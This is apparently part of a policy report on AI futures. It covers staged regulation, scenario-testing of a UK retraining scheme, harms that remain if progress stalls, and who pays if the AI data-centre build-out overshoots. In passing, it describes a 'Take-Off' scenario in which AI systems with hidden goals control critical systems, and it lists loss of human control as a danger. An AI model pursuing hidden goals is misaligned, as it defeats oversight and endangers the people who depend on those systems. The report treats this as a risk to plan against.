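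Governments can also put a time limit on a decision not to regulate. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. A three-year gap in the 2020s would probably do little harm if transformative AI arrived in 2045, but if it arrived in 2028, states could not use those laws when they needed them most.

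Governments can also use their powers in stages, intervening more only as evidence of danger grows. Developers might begin by reporting the results of their own tests. If a test revealed a dangerous ability, officials could require safeguards and an independent check. If the safeguards failed, officials could delay the model's release for 30 days, and only a court could extend the delay. The law should also set out how to ease these restrictions. Otherwise a government that tightened its rules after a scare in 2027 might still be enforcing them in 2035, long after the model was obsolete.

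### Testing one policy in two futures

The Government Office for Science suggests that policy teams ask what each of its scenarios would mean for their own area. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, the British government offers a one-year retraining course to anyone who loses an office job because of AI. It pays for 50,000 places a year at £20,000 each, which costs £1 billion.

Officials first write down what must be true for the scheme to work. They must be able to identify the people who have lost jobs because of AI, the course must have places for nearly all of them, and there must be work for them afterwards.

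They then try the scheme in "Slow Burn", the scenario in which AI progress slows after 2028. In this scenario, AI mainly affects junior staff, and large firms often hire fewer people rather than lay staff off. Suppose 40,000 people a year lose their jobs and another 60,000 never get a first one. The scheme has 10,000 empty places, but the 60,000 can't apply. Those who do retrain can move into health and education, which lose few jobs to AI.

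In "Take-Off", the fastest scenario, the best AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. Suppose two million office workers lose their jobs in one year. The scheme has room for one in 40 of them. Offering them all a place would cost £40 billion, and many would finish their course to find that AI could already do the work. These workers would need money quickly more than training.

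The scheme fails for a different reason in each future, so the officials open it to young people who can't find a first job, and favour courses for work that AI does badly, such as nursing or electrical repairs. They also build a payment system that could send £1,000 a month to two million people, and draft the law that Parliament would have to pass before anyone used the system. It costs £20 million a year to maintain.

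Finally, they run the test again. In "Slow Burn", 100,000 people are now eligible for 50,000 places, so officials must decide who goes first or pay for more places. The unused payment system adds 2% to the cost of the scheme. In "Take-Off", retraining still reaches very few people, but six months of payments would cost £12 billion and give the government time to plan something more lasting.

Both changes look worthwhile, because one fixes a fault that matters even if AI disappoints and the other is a low-cost precaution. A thorough team would also test the "Open Frontier" scenario, in which progress slows but many people lose their jobs anyway.

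### Harms that remain if progress stops

Governments would still need to work on AI security if progress stopped, because people could do a great deal of damage with the models that already exist. The Government Office for Science lists cyberattacks, misuse of scientific knowledge, loss of human control and dependence on AI as dangers that don't require dramatic new capabilities. The scenarios "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" have the same low score for capability, but "Slow Burn", where defenders mostly keep up with attackers, scores 4 out of 5 for security. "Open Frontier" scores only 2, and attackers there generally stay ahead, partly because anyone can download a model that is nearly as good as the best.

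A stall would give both defenders and attackers years to study the same models. Defenders could repair the weaknesses those models can find, but attackers could discover new uses for them, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Safety research might also shrink, as it does in "Slow Burn" when investors cut their spending.

Unreliable systems become more dangerous as people depend on them more. Suppose a hospital lets AI handle 20,000 appointments a month and it gets 98% right. That means 400 mistakes a month, and after a few years the hospital may have no staff who can run the booking system by hand. Governments could require essential services to keep a manual fallback and practise using it, as many organisations did before the year 2000. Personal dependence is harder to deal with. In "Slow Burn", many young people rely on AI companions for friendship, therapy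 or romance and become less willing to form human relationships.

Job losses could also continue for years as companies reorganise around existing AI systems. In "Slow Burn", workers who change careers often take large pay cuts, and few new kinds of job appear. Officials could easily miss the early signs, because redundancy figures don't count people who were never hired. A firm that stops hiring trainee accountants may be short of experienced ones ten years later. Labour ministries should track first jobs and starting pay as well as unemployment.

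Some experts would put these problems first. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI's economic effects to take decades, argue for making society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and oppose drastic measures aimed at superintelligence. Leicht's *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* has similar priorities, although he expects human-level AI within a few years. He thinks detailed rules for superintelligence written today would mostly address the wrong things, because nobody knows what such systems will be like. He would work first on jobs, fair access to AI across countries, and governments' ability to understand the technology. He fears that mass unemployment or war could otherwise make sensible decisions about superintelligence almost impossible.

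But resilience works only if a society can survive its first serious failure and learn from it. In "Take-Off", AI systems with hidden goals already have significant control over critical systems, and better unemployment insurance or safer hospital software would do little about that. Leicht's argument also assumes a gap, probably of years, between human-level AI and superintelligence, and he says it does not apply to a rapid intelligence explosion. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before makes a short gap more plausible. Governments should fund resilience first because it is useful in every case, but they also need to test unreleased models and have a lawful way to stop a dangerous one.

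### Keeping capacity through a false stall

A government is most likely to close its AI teams after a disappointing year, when budgets are tight and the experts look unnecessary. The false stalls of 2024 and 2025 both ended within months. A government could have avoided overreacting to either by keeping its testing team until the evidence had pointed to a stall for two years.

Suppose a team costs $50 million a year, so keeping it for two extra years costs $100 million. If there is a 10% chance that rapid progress resumes in that time, keeping the team is worthwhile if it would then prevent at least $1 billion in damage. SB 53 uses the same figure as the minimum property damage for a catastrophe. This calculation depends on the team being able to prevent that much damage, which is a reason to check its work regularly.

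Evidence about AI progress should include models that companies have not released. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic is clear only when those models are counted, so officials who can test only public products might mistake a company's decision to hold back a model for a technical limit. The right to inspect unreleased models should be among the last things a government gives up.

If the evidence still points to a stall after two years, the government can shrink its programme in steps. It can stop hiring, let restrictions expire, and move some testers to checking the AI that hospitals and tax offices already use, which would keep their skills current. A small core team could keep testing new models and run a yearly emergency exercise, and former staff could agree to return at short notice. Legislators could fund the core team for five years at a time, so that cuts in a single year's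 budget would not close it.

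## Who pays if the AI build-out is not needed?

Companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres for AI demand they expect but do not yet have. If the demand falls short, technology companies and their shareholders will lose first, because they will own buildings and chips that earn too little. Contracts that companies and regulators are signing now will partly determine how much of the loss then reaches lenders, electricity customers, taxpayers and workers.

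The world invested $565 billion in data centres in 2025. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected another $4 trillion of related investment by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The agency expects data centres' annual electricity use to double to about 1,000 terawatt-hours by then, and AI facilities to account for about three quarters of the increase. If half of that AI growth does not happen, data centres will use roughly 190 terawatt-hours less than projected, more than half of the United Kingdom's annual use.

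Even 1,000 terawatt-hours would be only about 3% of the world's electricity, so the world could easily absorb a shortfall in demand. Individual regions might not, because data centres are concentrated in a few places. The IEA says planned capacity in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland far exceeds what the local grids can support, and that companies will not build all of it. The shortages that slow construction also offer some protection against overbuilding, because a company can still cancel a data centre that is waiting for a transformer.

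### From technology companies to their lenders

The companies that own the largest data centres, known as hyperscalers, used to pay for most of their investment out of profits. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026), that changed in 2025, when AI companies' investment outgrew the cash they generated. The Bank counts five hyperscalers: Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

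The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion. Those commitments include leases and guarantees that support separate companies set up to own data centres.

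Who loses money depends on the guarantees. Suppose one of these separate companies builds a data centre for $10 billion, with $2 billion from investors and $8 billion from lenders. An AI developer agrees to rent it for $1.2 billion a year, of which $900 million goes to the lenders. If the developer fails and the next tenant pays only $600 million a year, the investors get nothing and the lenders receive $300 million a year less than they are owed. If a hyperscaler had guaranteed the original rent, it would have to pay the missing $600 million a year, and the investors and lenders would lose nothing.

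Outsiders often can't tell which of these arrangements applies. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular because technology companies invest in AI developers, which spend the money on those companies' chips and data centres. If a developer fails, its backer loses an investment and a customer.

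Chips are harder to finance than buildings because nobody knows how long they will stay useful. Most AI debt so far runs for more than ten years and has paid for buildings, but the July report cites an estimate that chips alone may need over $2 trillion in the next five years. A company that borrows for ten years at 7% and repays in equal instalments still owes nearly 60% of the loan after five years. If its chips have stopped earning money by then, the lender can repossess very little of value. Demand for older chips has held up well so far, but partly because newer ones are scarce.

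Hyperscalers have profitable businesses outside AI and mostly high credit ratings, so they could survive large losses. Smaller companies that borrow to rent out AI chips are much weaker. A fund that holds shares in such companies had lost over 43% of its value in 2026 by the time of the IEA's report. Some private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, have become choosier about data-centre deals, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). In a downturn, these smaller borrowers will probably default first.

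### Official estimates of the damage

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Bank of England have both modelled a fall in AI valuations. The IMF modelled a mild version in October 2025, which its *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) used as a reference in January. *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026) reports a more severe IMF scenario from October 2026, in which disappointing productivity or profits cause a sharp fall in AI investment and asset prices.

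| Scenario | Assumptions | Loss compared with the main forecast |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, used in January 2026 | A moderate fall in AI shares and generally tighter credit | Global growth 0.4% lower in 2026 |
| Bank of England, July 2026 | US shares fall 45% over six quarters, companies pay 3.5 percentage points more to borrow relative to safe rates, and the dollar weakens | UK output 2.2 percentage points lower |
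| IMF, October 2026 | AI investment and asset prices fall sharply | World output 1.1% lower and US output 1.8% lower by 2028 |

A 1.1% loss of world output is worth well over $1 trillion a year. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, puts the loss at up to 1.3 percentage points of global growth in 2028. This appears to be a different measure of the same scenario. An IMF official told Reuters that even this scenario would probably not cause a global recession. The IMF has not said how likely the scenario is.

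The two institutions describe similar ways the damage would spread. Companies stop building, households with shares feel poorer and spend less, and exporters of chips and servers lose orders. Credit then becomes more expensive for everyone. In the Bank's scenario, more expensive credit causes about half of the damage to the British economy, and falling share prices cause about 36%. A British manufacturer that has never bought AI could therefore suffer if its bank loan costs more.

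AI shares could also fall because of cheap competition, as in the UK's "Open Frontier" scenario. The IMF's April *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warned that this could happen even if AI made the rest of the economy more productive. Customers would get cheap AI, but the investors who funded it would lose money.

These estimates could be too low. In the Bank's scenario, the British and American government bond markets keep working normally, and the Bank says the consequences could be worse if they did not. Inflation may also make central banks slower than usual to help. The IMF expects global inflation of 4.7% in 2026 (The Irish Times, *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy*, 2026), and the Bank of England has recently raised interest rates.

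Markets had a small test in one week of November 2026, when companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of value but the damage to other markets was limited. The Bank also found that British banks had passed stress tests at least as severe as its AI scenario. It has since announced changes that would let banks hold less capital, which should free about £100 billion for lending. Holding less capital makes sense if the danger lies mainly outside the banks, but it leaves them with less protection if the Bank has misjudged how losses would spread.

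### Power lines for data centres that never open

An electricity company that builds a line for a data centre usually recovers the cost over several decades through its customers' bills. If the data centre uses less power than expected, it pays less of that cost. Other customers usually pay the difference, though the regulator may make the company's shareholders pay it if the investment was careless.

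The IEA has found no consistent link between data-centre growth and electricity prices, according to TechRadar's *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids*. Other customers may benefit where the grid has spare capacity and data-centre operators cover their own costs, because more users then share the cost of existing lines. Households may pay more where the utility has to build new lines and substations and spreads the cost across all its customers.

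Many American regulators now approve tariffs (sets of prices and conditions) that make large electricity users pay for the capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it. Ohio's regulator approved one in July 2025 for AEP Ohio, which delivers electricity to about 1.5 million customers. Under it, new data centres that need more than 25 megawatts must pay each month for at least 85% of the capacity they signed up for. They must do so for up to 12 years, including four years to build up to full use. Owners must also show that they can afford the payments, and must pay an exit fee if they cancel.

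Suppose AEP Ohio builds lines for 1,000 megawatts of data centres, at a cost of $100 million a year, but demand reaches only 500 megawatts. Data centres pay $100,000 a year for each megawatt, and the other 1.5 million customers share the remaining cost. These costs are invented, and the table shows one year after the four-year build-up.

| What happens | Data centres pay | Other customers owe | Average per customer |
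|---|---|---|---|
| All the demand comes | $100 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Every site uses half its capacity, with no minimum payment | $50 million | $50 million | $33 |
| Every site uses half its capacity, with the 85% minimum | $85 million | $15 million | $10 |
| Half the sites go bankrupt and pay nothing, with the 85% minimum | $50 million | $50 million | $33 |

The tariff cuts other customers' share by 70% if the data centres stay in business. If half of them go bankrupt, the tariff protects other customers only to the extent that exit fees and any money paid in advance cover the gap. The contracts also end long before the lines wear out. If the lines last 40 years and the data centres leave after 12, other customers could pay for the remaining 28 unless someone else needs the power.

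The tariff also discourages speculative requests. Before the regulator approved the tariff, developers had asked AEP Ohio for about 30,000 megawatts. Afterwards, the total fell to about 13,000. Some developers had probably asked several electricity companies for power for the same project. AEP Ohio can now avoid building lines for demand that would not have appeared, which may save customers more than the minimum payments do.

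AEP Ohio only delivers electricity, so its tariff doesn't cover the cost of power stations. Customers in Ohio share that cost with customers in 12 other states and Washington, DC, through a market run by the grid operator PJM, which pays power stations in advance to be available. The market's independent monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the cost for the year from June 2025 to data centres, including some that had not yet opened. If those data centres never open, customers will still have paid for the power stations to be available.

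### Two mistaken energy forecasts

A promise to pay for unused power is useful only if the courts enforce it and the customer can pay. In the 1970s the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities in the north-western United States, began building five nuclear plants. Planners expected electricity demand to grow by about 7% a year, doubling every decade, but rising prices and a recession slowed that growth sharply. Meanwhile, delays, design changes and high interest rates pushed the expected cost of the five plants to about $24 billion, several times the original estimate.

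The group cancelled plants 4 and 5 in January 1982. Eighty-eight utilities had promised to pay for the plants whether or not they produced electricity, and investors had bought the bonds because of that promise. In June 1983 Washington State's supreme court ruled that the state's public utilities had never had the legal power to make that promise. The next month the group defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, at the time the largest municipal bond default in American history. Bondholders later recovered part of their money through lawsuits.

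Electricity customers paid for two of the other plants, 1 and 3. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, had agreed to cover their debts, and its contracts held up in court. Neither plant ever opened, but Bonneville's customers paid for them for decades. Whether households or investors paid for the same forecast therefore depended on whether the contracts held. The companies that sign data-centre contracts have clearer legal authority to make them, so bankruptcy is a bigger threat to those contracts than a court ruling.

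Congress created the US Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980, after two oil shocks, to help companies make fuel from coal and shale, expecting oil to stay scarce and become more expensive. The corporation had about $20 billion to start with and the prospect of up to $88 billion. Its target was the equivalent of 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987. Oil prices fell instead, companies abandoned their projects, and Congress closed the corporation in 1986. The few plants it supported produced at most a few per cent of the target.

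Taxpayers lost much less than $20 billion because the corporation mainly promised to top up the price of fuel that a plant produced, so it owed nothing for plants that nobody built. The Department of Energy took a bigger risk by guaranteeing a loan for Great Plains, a plant in North Dakota that turned coal into gas. The owners abandoned the plant in 1985 and left the department with about $1.5 billion of debt. The department sold the plant three years later for $85 million and a share of future profits.

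A government that wants more computing power for its researchers can limit its losses by agreeing to pay for computing only as suppliers deliver it, so that it stops paying if a project fails. If it guarantees a developer's loan instead, it can end up owning a half-empty data centre. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal guarantee could help finance AI chips, but quickly withdrew the remark. David Sacks, the White House adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI.

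### Budgets that count on AI

A slump would reduce governments' tax revenue even if they never rescued a company. They may lose more if they have already planned to spend the revenue they expected from faster growth.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for the US Congress, assumes in its February 2026 outlook that AI will add only about 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. By the CBO's rule of thumb, losing that much growth would add roughly $300 billion to deficits over ten years. The CBO already expects those deficits to total more than $20 trillion, so an AI disappointment would make its forecast only slightly worse.

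In the CBO's long-term alternative scenarios, productivity grows half a percentage point a year faster or slower than in its main forecast. After 30 years, this leaves federal debt lower or higher by roughly 40 to 50% of GDP. A politician who says AI will pay down the debt is counting on something like the faster-growth scenario, and should explain which taxes would rise or which programmes would shrink in the slower one.

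In November 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility, the British government's independent forecaster, cut its forecast for productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points a year. That change alone lowered expected tax revenue in 2029–30 by about £16 billion. The office made the cut because of years of weak productivity, not bad news about AI, but a finance minister who had counted on AI to add 0.3 points a year would face a gap of about the same size if the gain never came.

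Interest rates could matter as much as growth. By the CBO's rule of thumb, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in interest rates costs the government about as much as losing 0.1 points of productivity growth. The Bank of England warns that if investors stopped expecting AI to speed up growth, they might demand higher interest from heavily indebted governments. But it also thinks the AI boom may be pushing up interest rates around the world, because companies building data centres compete with other borrowers for savings. A bust could therefore make government borrowing cheaper. It is unclear which effect would be larger, so a finance ministry should test its budget against both.

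Some state and county budgets are more exposed than national ones. California relies heavily on income tax from people with high pay and investment gains, and in November 2025 its Legislative Analyst warned that enthusiasm for AI shares was behind much of the recent growth in that revenue. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centres provide more than a third of the main budget, largely through a yearly tax on the value of computer equipment. Because servers lose value quickly, this revenue would start to fall within a year or two if companies stopped replacing them. Places like these could spend part of the money on one-off projects instead of permanent salaries.

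### Jobs that depend on construction

A data centre employs far more people during construction than after it opens, so electricians and builders would be among the first workers to lose their jobs. Such losses can be sudden. When Exxon cancelled a huge oil-shale project in western Colorado on 2 May 1982, more than 2,000 people lost their jobs.

Many of the other workers at risk are in Asia. Trade in AI goods such as chips and servers grew by 29% between 2023 and 2025, more than three times as fast as world trade overall. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were over 80% higher than a year earlier. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports that booming exports are hiding weak consumer spending in several Asian economies. A fall in American orders would expose that weakness.

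Office workers might do better, since weaker AI would replace fewer of them. But a crash can come while companies are still adopting existing systems, and some workers could face automation and a recession at the same time.

### What spare capacity might be worth

The case for not worrying too much about overbuilding rests largely on the history of fibre-optic cable. In the late 1990s telephone and internet companies laid tens of millions of miles of it across the United States, expecting internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. Engineers also found ways to send far more data through each fibre, so most of the new cable lay unused. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in 2002 with debts of about $12 billion. A Singaporean company then bought a 61.5% stake in it for $250 million.

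Internet traffic eventually caught up with fibre capacity. Google and others bought unused fibre cheaply, and the abundant capacity helped make online video affordable. Society got a useful network, but most of the original investors did not get their money back, so this example should not reassure lenders.

AI data centres would keep only part of their value during a similar wait. Fibre can sit in the ground for 20 years and still work well. A chip left unused for five years will still run, but newer chips may do the same work with so much less electricity that few customers want the old one. Buildings last longer, although the Bank of England points out that an advanced data centre can become outdated if it can't support the latest chips. Power lines and substations are most like fibre, because factories, electric cars and heat pumps can use them too if they are in the right place.

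Some energy projects from the 1980s were also useful later. The North Dakota coal plant that the government sold for $85 million still operates. The Washington utility group, now called Energy Northwest, is planning small reactors with money from Amazon, which wants more electricity partly for its data centres. That demand came about 40 years after the default, much too late to help the bondholders.

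Universities and public laboratories could gain sooner. After a crash, companies might rent out AI chips for little more than the cost of electricity, and researchers could use them for climate models or drug research before the chips became obsolete. A research council could agree in advance which projects would get the extra computing time and how much it would pay for it.
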